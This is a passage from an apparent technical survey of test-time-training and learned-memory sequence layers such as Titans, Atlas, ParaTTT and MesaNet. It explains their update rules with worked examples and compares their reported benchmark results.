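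LaCT also averages the momentum settings of all the tokens in a chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* derives a formula that keeps each token's own step size, momentum and forgetting, though it still computes all gradients at the start of the chunk. The resulting model retrieved a hidden passkey with over 90% accuracy in texts eight times as long as those it was trained on.

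### How much the memory contributes

When a model combines a TTT memory with attention, good results don't show that the memory produced them. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma et al., 2026) trained a 340-million-parameter LaCT model without an attention window. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 463, compared with 27 for Gated DeltaNet, which needs no window.

In Universal Test-Time Training, by Cai and colleagues, all layers of a network share one memory. In the main version, this memory is a pool of small neural networks, 48 in the smaller model and 96 in the larger. Each head picks one network to write to and one to read from. In the control version, heads can pick only from the four networks that belong to their own layer. At the end of each chunk, the shared version adds up the gradients from all layers and updates the pool once, so a layer near the input can read what a layer near the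 output wrote during the previous chunk.

All the models below except the last have a 4,096-token attention window. The scores are percentages on RULER, a set of retrieval tests. Cai and colleagues report averages over four text lengths. The columns that exclude the 4,000-token length average their scores at the other three lengths.

| Model | 124M parameters, all lengths | 124M, without 4,000 | 760M, all lengths | 760M, without 4,000 |
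|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention window only | 14.5 | 10.4 | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 12.3 | 8.5 | 21.5 | 15.2 |
| LaCT, published version | 8.5 | 6.7 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| Separate memories | 12.8 | 8.6 | 25.7 | 19.2 |
| Shared memory | 15.5 | 11.8 | 27.9 | 19.1 |
| Full attention | 16.5 | 14.1 | 34.2 | 31.6 |

The shortest texts fit almost entirely into the first chunk, before the memory has stored anything, so scores on them are weak evidence of how well the memory stores information. When these texts are excluded, sharing still helps the small model but no longer helps the larger one. On longer texts, only the shared memory beats the plain attention window in the small model, while all the memories beat it in the larger model, though full attention still scores much higher.

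Cai and colleagues also switched off the writes in the trained 124-million-parameter model, which raised its perplexity on books by only about 0.8%. Most of the model's predictions evidently didn't need the inner loop, although an average over all tokens can hide a larger effect on the few that depend on distant text.

The view-synthesis experiments by Cai and colleagues are a cleaner test, because attention there stays within a single image and information from other images has to pass through the memory. Sharing the memory between layers raised image accuracy by 0.92 decibels. Blocking the third layer from reading what the eighth had written lowered accuracy by 0.69 decibels, while blocking a layer from reading its own writes lowered it by at most 0.06 decibels. The trained network therefore relied on passing information between layers through the memory, which separate memories don't allow.

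### Drift over many updates

A memory that learns from each new chunk can lose what it learned from earlier ones. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, note that LaCT works best in view synthesis when one chunk holds the entire input, which defeats the purpose of a memory for long sequences. Their remedy adds a second step after each update:

W ← W′ − λF ⊙ (W′ − W\*)

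Here W′ is the memory after the gradient step, and W\* is an anchor, a moving average of the memory's past weights. F estimates the importance of each weight from the size of its past updates, and λ sets the overall strength of the pull back towards the anchor. This pull mainly affects important weights and, like a forget gate, does not follow the gradient of the inner loss.

On videos split into four chunks, this raised accuracy on new scenes from 26.9 to about 30 decibels. The gain depended on the anchor moving slowly, since an anchor that moved to the current weights at every chunk gave only 27.0. Error on the training videos rose by about 16%, so the pull toward the anchor seems to work by preventing overfitting. Ma and colleagues lacked the data and computing power to test the much longer sequences for which they designed the method.

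### Training deep memories in parallel

Using larger chunks makes deep memories faster, but the gradients are outdated. Loo and colleagues found a way to compute nearly exact gradients in parallel. In a neural network, the gradient for each layer's weights is the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. If the error signals for all tokens were known in advance, the weights could be computed with additive updates like those in linear attention, which are easy to parallelize.

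ParaTTT first sets all the error signals in the hidden layers to zero as an initial guess. It computes the resulting memories, uses them to compute new error signals, and repeats. The last layer of the memory is linear, so the delta rule's chunked algorithm handles it exactly. Once the signals stop changing, they match those of exact token-by-token gradient descent. In the basic version, each round makes at least one more token exact, so a text of 4,096 tokens needs at most 4,096 rounds, though Loo and colleagues use two in practice.

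On a randomly initialized memory, two rounds were as accurate as mini-batches of about five tokens and 32 times faster. A full 340-million-parameter model trained 4.9 times faster than one with TTT-MLP, but only about a third as fast as models with linear memories.

| Model | Perplexity, 340M | Fact retrieval, 340M (%) | Perplexity, 1.3B | Fact retrieval, 1.3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.57 | 32.5 | 15.78 | 59.0 |
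| TTT-MLP | 26.12 | 33.1 | not tested | not tested |
| ParaTTT | 25.46 | 41.9 | 15.21 | 62.8 |
| Transformer | 25.34 | 54.6 | 15.04 | 75.3 |

On the retrieval test, in which models must find facts in web pages, TTT-MLP gained almost nothing over a linear memory, while ParaTTT gained 9 points at the smaller size and 4 at the larger. More accurate gradients are probably only part of the reason. ParaTTT also starts each text with a memory that returns zero but can already pass error signals to its hidden layer. Without this feature, the smaller model's retrieval score fell to 36.6%. Loo and colleagues trained each version once and did not match the models for computation or memory size.

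A model trained with ParaTTT can also run with more or fewer rounds than it used in training. More rounds bring the inner loop closer to exact gradient descent, but a model trained with two rounds slowly got worse as the number increased, apparently because its slow weights had adapted to the approximation. The model makes exact updates when it generates text one token at a time, and its retrieval remained strong in that setting. Loo and colleagues made the model less sensitive to the number of rounds by varying it during training, but some mismatch remained.

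## Titans, Atlas and other learned memory modules

TTT layers train their memory by plain gradient descent, but optimizers for ordinary training usually do more. Two common additions are momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights as a forget gate does. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), first posted at the end of 2024, builds both into the inner loop. The three Google researchers have since co-written three successors, which change the inner loss, the optimizer and the timing of the updates.

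### Momentum and decay in the inner loop

The memory in Titans is a small neural network f with weights W, normally two or more layers deep. Its inner loss is that of a TTT layer, L(W) = |f(k; W) − v|². The layer also keeps a second set of numbers, U, with one entry for each weight. At each token it computes the gradient ∇L at the current W and then makes two updates:

U ← μU − η∇L

W ← αW + U

The step size η sets how strongly the current token's gradient counts. The momentum gate μ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous step carries over. A value near 0 removes most of the earlier tokens' gradients from the current step, which should help when the text changes subject. The forget gate α has the same range as in Gated DeltaNet, though the original paper writes this gate as 1 − α. The layer computes η, μ and α from the current token. With μ = 0 and α = 1, the two updates reduce to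 the single step of a TTT layer.

Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the loss is half the squared error, and every token brings the same pair, key 1 and value 6. With η = 0.5 and no momentum, the weight goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. With μ = 0.5, it goes to 3, 6, 7.5 and 7.5. Momentum brings the weight to the correct value of 6 by the second token, but the third update moves it past 6 even though the gradient there is zero. So momentum, like the forget gate, can raise the inner loss on the current token, even if it speeds up descent over many steps.

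Titans also differs from Gated DeltaNet in that it computes the error before it erases. Suppose a linear memory returns 5 for a key of length one, the new value is 6, and the forget gate is 0, which erases the whole memory. With a full step and no momentum, Gated DeltaNet erases the memory first, computes an error of 6 and writes 6. Titans computes an error of 1 from the old memory, then erases that memory and writes 1, so the memory returns 1 for that key instead of 6.

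Titans computes its gradients a chunk at a time, as TTT layers do. Once these gradients are known, the momentum update is linear, so Titans can compute it for the whole chunk in parallel.

### Surprise and human memory

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient ∇L the surprise of a token, because people better remember events that violate their expectations. The gradient is large when the memory's answer to the token's key is far from the token's value. The delta rule updates the memory with the same gradient, so by this definition a DeltaNet also stores tokens according to their surprise. This surprise reflects the error in the memory's answer, not the network's error in predicting the next word. A word that the network failed to predict can leave the memory almost unchanged if the memory already returns the right value for the word's key.

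U holds the gradients of earlier tokens, so momentum repeats the writes of those tokens and adds nothing about the keys and values that follow. If μ stays at 0.9, the repeated writes of one surprising token add up to ten times its first write, before any later corrections. This strengthens the memory of the surprising token but not of the tokens after it, unless the gates have learned to give them larger steps. Titans explains momentum with a second analogy that doesn't match these equations, in which a startling event holds a person's attention for some time, so the person also remembers what comes after it.

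### Combining the memory with attention

Behrouz and colleagues treat attention as a precise short-term memory and the small network as a long-term one, and they try three ways of combining them. All three also place a few learned vectors, called persistent memory, at the start of the input. These vectors stay fixed during use, so they are the same for every text.

In "memory as a context", the layer cuts the text into segments. It queries the memory with the tokens of each new segment and puts the retrieved vectors in front of that segment. Attention then covers the persistent vectors, the retrieved vectors and the segment together, and the layer writes attention's output to the memory. Attention can therefore give little weight to irrelevant retrieved vectors, and it also filters what the memory stores.

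In "memory as a gate", sliding-window attention and the memory process the same input side by side, and the layer multiplies their outputs. In "memory as a layer", the memory processes the input first and passes its output to sliding-window attention. Most earlier hybrids stack their layers this way. The memory can also serve as the only sequence layer, without attention.

### Other losses and other ways to forget

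Titans uses the same squared-error loss as earlier layers. In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observed that nearly all existing sequence layers use either this loss or the dot-product loss of linear attention. Their framework, Miras, has four free choices: the inner loss, the structure of the memory, the rule for retaining old content, and the optimizer.

The framework rests on another way of writing a gradient step. If W′ is the old memory, the step W′ − η∇L is exactly the W that minimizes

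∇L·(W − W′) + |W − W′|²/(2η)

The first term is a linear estimate of how the loss will change, and the second penalizes moving away from the old memory. Setting the derivative to zero gives ∇L + (W − W′)/η = 0, which is the gradient step. If we add a penalty on the size of the weights, |W|²/(2a), the minimum becomes α(W′ − η∇L), with α = a/(a + η). A forget gate therefore minimizes an objective that also penalizes large weights, although it isn't a gradient step on the squared error. Designers can derive new layers by changing the loss or the penalties.

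Changing the loss mainly changes how much large errors alter the memory. The table shows the size of the write for a linear memory, relative to the write for an error of 1.

| Inner loss | Error of 1 | Error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 10 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed absolute error | 1 | 100 |
| Huber loss with threshold 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Huber loss equals half the squared error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. This limits the size of the gradient, and therefore of each write to memory, which is a standard precaution against outliers. Yaad, a Miras layer, uses a loss of this type and computes the threshold from each token. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to a coping mechanism that protects people from extreme memories.

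A second layer, Moneta, uses the cubed error and a different penalty on the size of the weights. It retrieves information well from meaningless filler text, which Behrouz and colleagues attribute to robustness against noise. But cubing gives a single large error more weight than squaring does, so any such robustness probably comes from the penalty. Behrouz and colleagues also tried other exponents and found no steady trend, with 3 the best and 4 the worst.

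The third layer, Memora, keeps the squared error and changes the retention rule. Its weights stay positive and add up to a fixed total, which prevents them from growing without limit. To write, the layer multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradient, rather than adding to the weight, and then rescales all the weights to restore the total.

### Fitting a window of tokens

All these layers compute their loss on the newest token alone. In Atlas, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replaced it with a weighted sum over the last c tokens:

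L(W) = Σ γᵢ|f(kᵢ; W) − vᵢ|²

The layer computes the weights γᵢ, which lie between 0 and 1, from the input, so it can leave irrelevant tokens out of the loss. With a window of one token (c = 1), this is the usual loss. If the window covers the whole text and the memory is linear, minimizing the loss exactly gives the Mesa layer.

The two pairs from the section on the delta rule, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1 and 0, show how a window helps. After the first write, the memory was (1, 0). A full step on a window of both pairs then gives (0.64, −0.48), the same as the delta rule, because the memory still returns the first value correctly and that pair adds no gradient. At the next token, the first pair is still in the window, but the memory now returns 0.64 for its key instead of 1, so its gradient adds 0.36 to the first entry of the memory. Each pair thus contributes to several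 updates, which can correct errors introduced by later writes.

Atlas also expands each key with products of its entries, so a key (a, b) becomes (1, a, b, a², ab, b²). A 64-dimensional key grows to 2,145 entries, so a linear memory can store correspondingly more independent keys, but it needs more weights. Atlas also replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, the optimizer LaCT uses. A version without Muon is called OmegaNet.

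### Experiments

The next table compares these designs at two sizes. Behrouz and colleagues trained the 760-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion. The last column gives the average score on eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning.

| Model | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B | Average score, 1.3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 18.53 | 52.3 |
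| TTT | 24.17 | not tested | not tested |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 16.42 | 55.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 15.91 | 56.2 |
| Titans, memory alone | 20.04 | 15.60 | 56.8 |
| Moneta | 21.18 | 15.52 | 56.5 |
| Yaad | 20.99 | 15.18 | 56.3 |
| Memora | 22.28 | 15.90 | 55.9 |
| OmegaNet | 19.16 | 14.91 | 57.2 |
| Atlas | 18.92 | 14.97 | 57.6 |

The Titans memory clearly beats the TTT layer and Gated DeltaNet, and at the smaller size it nearly matches Gated DeltaNet with attention. The best hybrid, memory as a gate, lowered perplexity to 18.61 at 760 million parameters. But the later papers mostly took their numbers for older designs from earlier papers instead of training all the models side by side, so small gaps are weak evidence that one design is better.

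These results don't clearly show that the new losses in Miras are an improvement. All three Miras layers do worse than Titans at the smaller size. At the larger size, Yaad has a lower perplexity than Titans but a slightly lower average score. When Behrouz and colleagues replaced Yaad's loss with a plain squared error, its average score fell only 0.9 points, from 54.0. It fell 2.4 points with a linear memory and 3.4 without the forget gate.

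Atlas gains more from its window than from its optimizer. In one experiment, Behrouz and colleagues found that shrinking the window to one token raised perplexity from 19.97 to 21.98, and leaving out the products of key entries raised it to 22.14. Removing the Muon optimizer lowered perplexity slightly, to 19.65. Muon's effect is also small in the table above, where it helps at one size and hurts at the other.

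For Titans, Behrouz and colleagues measured the effect of each part on perplexity and on accuracy with long texts:

| Version of the Titans memory | Perplexity | Long-text accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 92.7 |
| Linear memory | 28.49 | 85.3 |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 87.1 |
| No decay | 29.04 | 85.6 |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 90.3 |

Both additions to the optimizer matter, particularly on long texts. But removing the convolution, a small filter that mixes each token's key, value and query with those of nearby tokens, raised perplexity almost as much, even though the convolution isn't part of the inner optimizer.

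The largest gains are in finding one item in a long text. In the hardest of three tests of this, at 16,000 tokens, TTT, DeltaNet and Mamba2 scored 0%. The Titans memory scored 80.6% alone and 95.2% when its output was given to attention as context. That test did not include older layers combined with attention, but the later Atlas experiments did. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet with attention scored 88.4%, the Titans memory alone 85.8%, and the Titans memory as context for attention 95.6%. Attention therefore explains much of the hybrids' lead over the older layers.

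On BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed for an answer through very long documents, Titans beat GPT-4. It also beat a version of Llama 3.1 with about 70 times as many parameters and a search system to find relevant passages. These comparisons favour Titans, because Behrouz and colleagues fine-tuned it for the benchmark and compared it with general-purpose models. Atlas did about as well as Titans up to a million tokens. At 10 million, Atlas still scored above 80%, while Titans' score had dropped.

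The same memories are much weaker at recalling many details from ordinary documents. On six tests of this kind, a Transformer averaged 53.6%, Atlas 43.7%, Titans 42.3% and Gated DeltaNet 40.3%. Atlas's window and stronger optimizer closed only about a tenth of the gap between Titans and the Transformer.

### Independent tests

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans from its description because no code was public. The original paper did not specify several details, including the number of attention heads and whether predictions should use all segments or only the last. They tested small models on filling in missing words, predicting which film a person will watch next, and forecasting the temperature of electrical transformers.

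The memory helped in their tests as well. In the film test, the ranking score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44 with the memory, compared with 0.45 for a standard model that reads the whole history at once. In the word test, the complete Titans model got 5.5% of the words right, compared with 5.2% without the memory and 5.6% for a standard model. The memory thus made up for most of what the model lost by cutting its input into segments. In forecasting, the memory alone beat two standard models, but its errors were larger than the original paper had reported.

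Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of a trained network and kept updating only the memory on new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes lowered it. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. This test differs from normal use, in which the memory processes each text once and is reset before the next. They reproduced the benefit of the memory on a small scale, but their texts had at most 512 tokens, so they did not test the claims about very long texts.

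Other follow-up work has examined what a memory should store. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) adds memories to already trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters by letting existing weight matrices change as the model reads a prompt. Earlier methods of this kind built the value to be stored from a learned mixture of neighbouring positions. This paper uses the layer's own input at the next position, passed through a learned matrix, so each write links the current token to what follows it.

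After further training, this raised scores on RULER, the set of retrieval tests used for Universal Test-Time Training, by 2.9 to 4.1 points over the original models. On questions about real long documents, Llama 3.1 gained 5.6 points and Mistral 3.7. With the same data, computation and update rule, the new target beat the mixtures by at least 5 points on RULER at every length, so the gain came from the target. During training, the layer makes the additive writes of linear attention. In use, it solves a squared-error problem exactly over up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt, so the inner loss changes between training and use while the target stays the same.

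### Memories that update at different rates

In all the layers described so far, the parameters that produce the keys, values and gates stay fixed after training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, drop this restriction in a model called Hope. They describe a network as a set of nested optimization problems and sort its parts by how often they update. A standard Transformer has only the two extremes, since attention responds to every token and the trained weights never change during use.

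Hope fills the range between them with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have stored, while slow blocks retain information longer. Behrouz and colleagues compare the blocks to brain waves of different frequencies, and current language models to patients who can't form new long-term memories. In the model, a block's rate is just the interval between its updates, and the comparison with the brain doesn't determine how long that interval should be.

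Their scheme also covers the optimizer. In Titans, adding −η∇L to the momentum U is itself a gradient step on the loss U·∇L, so momentum is a small memory of past gradients. Titans therefore has three nested levels: ordinary training, the memory and the momentum. By this broad definition, even the optimizer of ordinary training contains a memory, so nested levels alone don't show that a model can learn new skills during use.

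The other part of Hope is a version of Titans that changes its own update rule. According to *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts this part to images, it couples five memories. One stores content, two produce the keys and values, and the last two control the step size and the forgetting. A text can therefore change how the layer stores later tokens as well as what it has already stored. Earlier networks called self-referential weight matrices also produced the quantities for their own updates, which they applied with the delta rule.

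Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on language modelling, long texts, learning a new language, adding new classes to a classifier and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and they describe the results as promising. An update rule that changes itself is harder to keep stable, because the layer can no longer rely on fixed parameters to keep its steps below the size at which errors start to grow. *VisionHOPE* reports that the unrestricted update was unstable on images, and adds a separate control on the step size.

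## The Mesa layer, which solves its inner problem exactly

Most of the layers described so far take a single gradient step per token, which doesn't guarantee a low inner loss. The Mesa layer computes the minimum directly by finding, at every token, the linear memory that best fits all the keys and values so far. The idea came from research on ordinary Transformers, which have no built-in inner loop but may learn one.

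### Gradient descent inside ordinary Transformers

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that this ability is a form of optimization. They hypothesized that a Transformer trained only to predict the next token learns to use gradient descent to fit a small model to its input sequence, and predicts with that model. Following Hubinger and colleagues, they called this process a mesa-optimizer because the Transformer learns it during training.

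The hypothesis was tested on synthetic sequences of vectors. In the simplest kind, each observation sᵢ₊₁ is the previous one, sᵢ, multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), plus a little noise. Every sequence has its own matrix, so a network has to estimate the matrix from the sequence and can't memorize it during training. The standard method is least squares, which picks the matrix Φ that minimizes ½Σ|sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ|².

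One linear attention layer can take a gradient step on this loss, because linear attention is equivalent to a squared-error step from an empty memory. Each observation is a key, the observation after it is the value, and the latest observation is the query. Each token must contain both an observation and its predecessor, because it has to supply both the key and the value.

For deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues found a construction that uses most of its layers to transform the inputs. A gradient step works poorly when the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. Each extra layer makes the curvature more even, which is called preconditioning, and with enough layers a single gradient step reaches the least-squares solution.

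The trained networks matched these constructions to varying degrees. In a single linear attention layer, the weights almost exactly matched the predicted form, and the prediction error equalled that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. In a six-layer linear network, a formula with 16 numbers per head reproduced the behaviour of 3,200 trained ones almost exactly. This formula was hard to relate to the multi-layer construction, so the researchers used probes, which are simple linear models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes predicted both the next observation and the preconditioned input more accurately in later layers and later in the sequence.

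Standard Transformers with softmax attention gave similar results. Their first attention layer learned to join each observation to the one before it, as the constructions require. The later layers behaved almost linearly when the observations had enough dimensions, and replacing any one of them with a linear layer trained to imitate it barely changed the error. As sequence length increased, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer Transformers fell almost exactly as the errors of three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm did. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to match the Transformers.

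### Limits of the evidence

The evidence is strongest for the single layer, where the weights themselves match, and less direct for deeper networks. Least squares suits these tasks so well that any accurate network will make similar errors, and the next observation can be decoded from its activations, whatever algorithm it runs. The preconditioning probe is stronger evidence, because that quantity has no obvious use unless the network is solving a least-squares problem.

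A rival explanation is that a Transformer finds the most similar past observation and predicts whatever followed it. Von Oswald and colleagues found that such matching got worse as the observations gained dimensions, while least squares was barely affected. Matching also relies on a sharp softmax, which the nearly linear later layers did not use. Both findings count against this explanation on these tasks. Matching could be much more useful in language, where exact repetitions are common, and the researchers call for more work outside their controlled setting.

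In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked when training leads to the one-step algorithm. They analysed a single linear attention layer on noise-free sequences in which each coordinate keeps its size and only changes its phase. They proved that training converges to one gradient step if the layer's weights start in a suitable diagonal form and the first vector's coordinates are, for example, independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If every sequence instead starts from a vector of ones, training does not lead to plain gradient descent, and in simulations the layer learned something closer to preconditioned gradient descent.

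A layer that learns the gradient step can still predict poorly. Zheng and colleagues proved that when the starting vectors are normally distributed, the layer's prediction averages only a fifth of the true value, however long the test sequence. Apart from terms that average out, the layer predicts each coordinate as its true value times cx², where x is the coordinate's size and c is a learned constant. The same c applies to every sequence. With a larger c, predictions for large coordinates would overshoot and dominate the loss, so training settles on a small c, equal to the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶. For a normal distribution with variance σ², this is 1/(5σ²), and since x² averages σ², cx² averages 1/5. Deeper networks may escape this limit, but the proof doesn't cover them.

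### The exact solution

If a Transformer needs many layers to approximate a least-squares solution, a single layer that computes the solution directly should be able to replace them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the Mesa layer, partly to test their hypothesis further. They built into it by hand the process they had called a mesa-optimizer when a Transformer learned it. A network with one softmax layer, to join neighbouring observations, and one Mesa layer outperformed Transformers with seven attention layers on the synthetic tasks.

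The Mesa layer minimizes the squared error over the whole context, plus a penalty on large weights:

L(Φ) = ½Σ|vᵢ − Φkᵢ|² + ½Λ|Φ|²

Here Λ is a positive number that the outer loop learns. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ΛΦ = Σ(vᵢ − Φkᵢ)kᵢᵀ. Let G be the sum of all vᵢkᵢᵀ and H the sum of all kᵢkᵢᵀ. Collecting the terms in Φ gives Φ(H + Λ) = G, with Λ now standing for Λ times the identity matrix, and therefore

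Φ = G(H + Λ)⁻¹

G is the memory of ordinary linear attention. H records which directions the keys have pointed in and how often. Because the loss is quadratic, these two matrices contain everything needed to find its minimum, so the layer can discard the tokens.

In the example with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1 and 0, G is (1, 0), and H has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). As Λ goes to zero, Φ approaches (1, −0.75), which gives the correct value for both keys, 1 for the first and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second. The delta rule got the second pair right but returned 0.64 for the first.

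The same solution can be written as an update to the previous memory. Without forgetting, the Mesa layer computes

Φ ← Φ + (v − Φk)kᵀ(H + Λ)⁻¹

where H already includes the new key. The error v − Φk is the one the delta rule uses, and only the direction of the write differs. When the second pair arrives, the memory is (1, 0) and the error is −0.6. The delta rule writes along the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first key. The Mesa layer writes along (0, 1.25), which is orthogonal to the first key and so leaves its answer alone. This is a step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

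The penalty Λ determines how far the layer goes towards the exact fit:

| Λ | Memory Φ | Answer to first key (correct: 1) | Answer to second key (correct: 0) | Second answer as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | (0.74, −0.40) | 0.74 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 1 | (0.45, −0.13) | 0.45 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 100 | (0.0099, −0.00005) | 0.0099 | 0.0059 | 60% |

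With a very large Λ, the layer behaves like linear attention with a smaller output, and the interference between the two keys returns in full.

Finding the exact minimum also doesn't guarantee accurate recall. Suppose a third pair arrives with key (0, 1) and value 1. No memory with two entries can fit all three pairs. The best fit is (0.58, 0.44), which returns 0.58, 0.70 and 0.44 instead of the correct 1, 0 and 1. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) accordingly describes the Mesa layer's solution as optimal among linear models.

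### Solving for every token at once

The original Mesa layer updated the inverse of H + Λ recursively as each token arrived. This takes little compute when generating text, but it prevents training from processing the tokens in parallel. Forgetting was also a problem, because shrinking H by a forget gate means dividing its inverse by the same number. This can make the inverse grow without limit, and the protective penalty Λ shrinks along with the contribution of the old keys. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that with 400 million parameters, this version trained about ten times more slowly than the new one, and its perplexity was about 23% worse because it couldn't use forget gates.

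MesaNet keeps G and H as separate memories and applies the same gates to both:

G ← αG + βvkᵀ, H ← αH + βkkᵀ

Λ stays outside the recursion, so it never decays. For each query q, the layer solves (H + Λ)q\* = q for q\* without computing an inverse, then reads Gq\* from the memory. This corrects the query before an ordinary linear-attention read. In the example, the query (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 1.25), which retrieves nothing stored under the first key.

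To find q\*, MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard algorithm from 1952 for equations of this type. It starts from a guess and computes how far (H + Λ)q\* is from q. It then adjusts the guess in a direction that doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. With exact arithmetic it needs at most as many steps as the key has dimensions, and it usually gets close much sooner. With two-dimensional keys and a negligible Λ, MesaNet's starting guess gives an answer of 0.44 for the second key, where the correct value is 0. The answer falls to 0.06 after one step and to 0 after two.

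Most of the computation in each step goes into multiplying H by a vector p. Since H is a sum of products kkᵀ, the result is Σk(k·p), which is linear attention with the keys also serving as values. MesaNet can therefore use the existing chunked algorithms for linear attention and run the solver for all tokens in parallel, without the outdated gradients that TTT layers rely on. Von Oswald and colleagues used 30 solver steps per token in training. The outer loop then computes its gradients as if the solver had found the exact answer.

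Solving millions of equations in a single pass could easily make training unstable. The researchers report few problems, but they had to scale keys and queries to length one and keep Λ above 0.25. They also capped the forget gate, because code often contains long runs of the same blank token, and these repeatedly added the same matrix to H.

### A variable number of steps

MesaNet can vary the number of steps, stopping as soon as the remaining error falls below a set fraction of its initial size. With that fraction set to one ten-thousandth, a billion-parameter model used about 9 steps on average and predicted text as well as it did with 30 steps everywhere.

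The savings come from large differences between heads. In almost every layer, one or two heads have equations that get harder to solve as the text grows, while the equations of the others stay easy. The harder heads often forget almost nothing. Cutting the number of steps equally for all heads mostly hurt predictions late in a text, whereas loosening the stopping threshold hurt early and late predictions about equally.

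MesaNet thus spends more computation on some sequences than on others, which von Oswald and colleagues compare to giving a model more computing time to improve its answers. A head needs more steps when H + Λ stretches some directions far more than others. But that depends on how the head's keys are distributed, which may be unrelated to how hard the text is to understand.

The extra computation remains MesaNet's biggest drawback. With k solver steps, the layer performs roughly k times as many operations as linear attention. Generation slows by much less than a factor of k because moving data takes up most of the time, and MesaNet generated text at speeds comparable to Gated DeltaNet's. The second matrix adds less than 1% to the combined memory use of the model and its state.

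### Results on language

MesaNet compares sequence layers within one shared architecture, at 140 million, 440 million and about a billion parameters. All the models trained on the same text from SlimPajama, a large public dataset, and each had its own tuned learning rate. This makes the comparison fairer than those in much of the work on Titans and its successors, which used one learning rate for all models. The table gives results after 50 billion training tokens. Perplexity is an average over six datasets, and recall is the average accuracy on six tests of finding information in a text.

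| Model | Perplexity, 140M | Perplexity, 440M | Perplexity, 1B | Recall, 440M (%) | Recall, 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 20.49 | 16.00 | 14.05 | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 20.35 | 15.79 | 13.87 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| MesaNet | 20.34 | 15.67 | 13.79 | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| Attention window of 1,024 tokens | not given | 15.88 | 13.97 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| Transformer | 19.89 | 15.66 | 13.79 | 50.0 | 52.3 |

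MesaNet has the lowest perplexity of the fixed-size memories in the table, but its lead over Gated DeltaNet is under 1% at every model size. Solving the inner problem exactly evidently improves average prediction only slightly. Recall improves more, by 3.3 percentage points over Gated DeltaNet in the medium model and 2.3 in the largest.

The Transformer is clearly ahead of MesaNet at the smallest size and level with it on average at the other two. At those two sizes, MesaNet predicts better in roughly the first 500 tokens of a text, and the Transformer predicts better after that. The Transformer also leads in recall by more than 10 points at both sizes. Better optimization can't close this recall gap, because a fixed-size memory loses details before the model receives the question that depends on them.

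At a billion parameters, MesaNet was better than the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet at learning to unscramble words from examples in the prompt. After 100 examples it solved 10.1% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the Transformer and 8.9% for Gated DeltaNet, though the Transformer was better at translation. On longer texts of up to 32,000 tokens, MesaNet's perplexity was about as good as Gated DeltaNet's. But attention restricted to the last 1,024 tokens did just as well and sometimes better, so low perplexity on a long text is weak evidence that a layer remembers the beginning of the text.

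Von Oswald and colleagues also used such restricted models to check the benchmarks. On eight popular tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning, a billion-parameter model whose attention covered only four tokens averaged 49.6%, compared with 51.6% for the full Transformer. Papers on new sequence layers often report averages over tests like these, which barely measure memory. On four tests that need more context, the four-token model scored 31.2%, Gated DeltaNet 44.8%, MesaNet 45.0% and the Transformer 45.5%.

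Exact minimization also rules out some useful behaviour. Delta-rule layers can count or track shuffled objects if their gates allow negative values, but in a Mesa layer a negative forget gate can give past errors a negative weight, and the inner loss may then have no minimum. MesaNet did learn to tell whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, but only with Λ fixed at 49 or more, where it is practically linear attention, and the MesaNet paper calls this "rather a bug than a feature".

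### Cheaper approximations

Later work has mostly tried to keep some of the benefit of H with less computation. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) starts from a proof that linear attention and the delta rule become the same layer once each is corrected with the exact inverse of H + Λ. Without the correction, the delta rule comes closer to the exact solution than linear attention does on average, at least for random keys and long enough texts.

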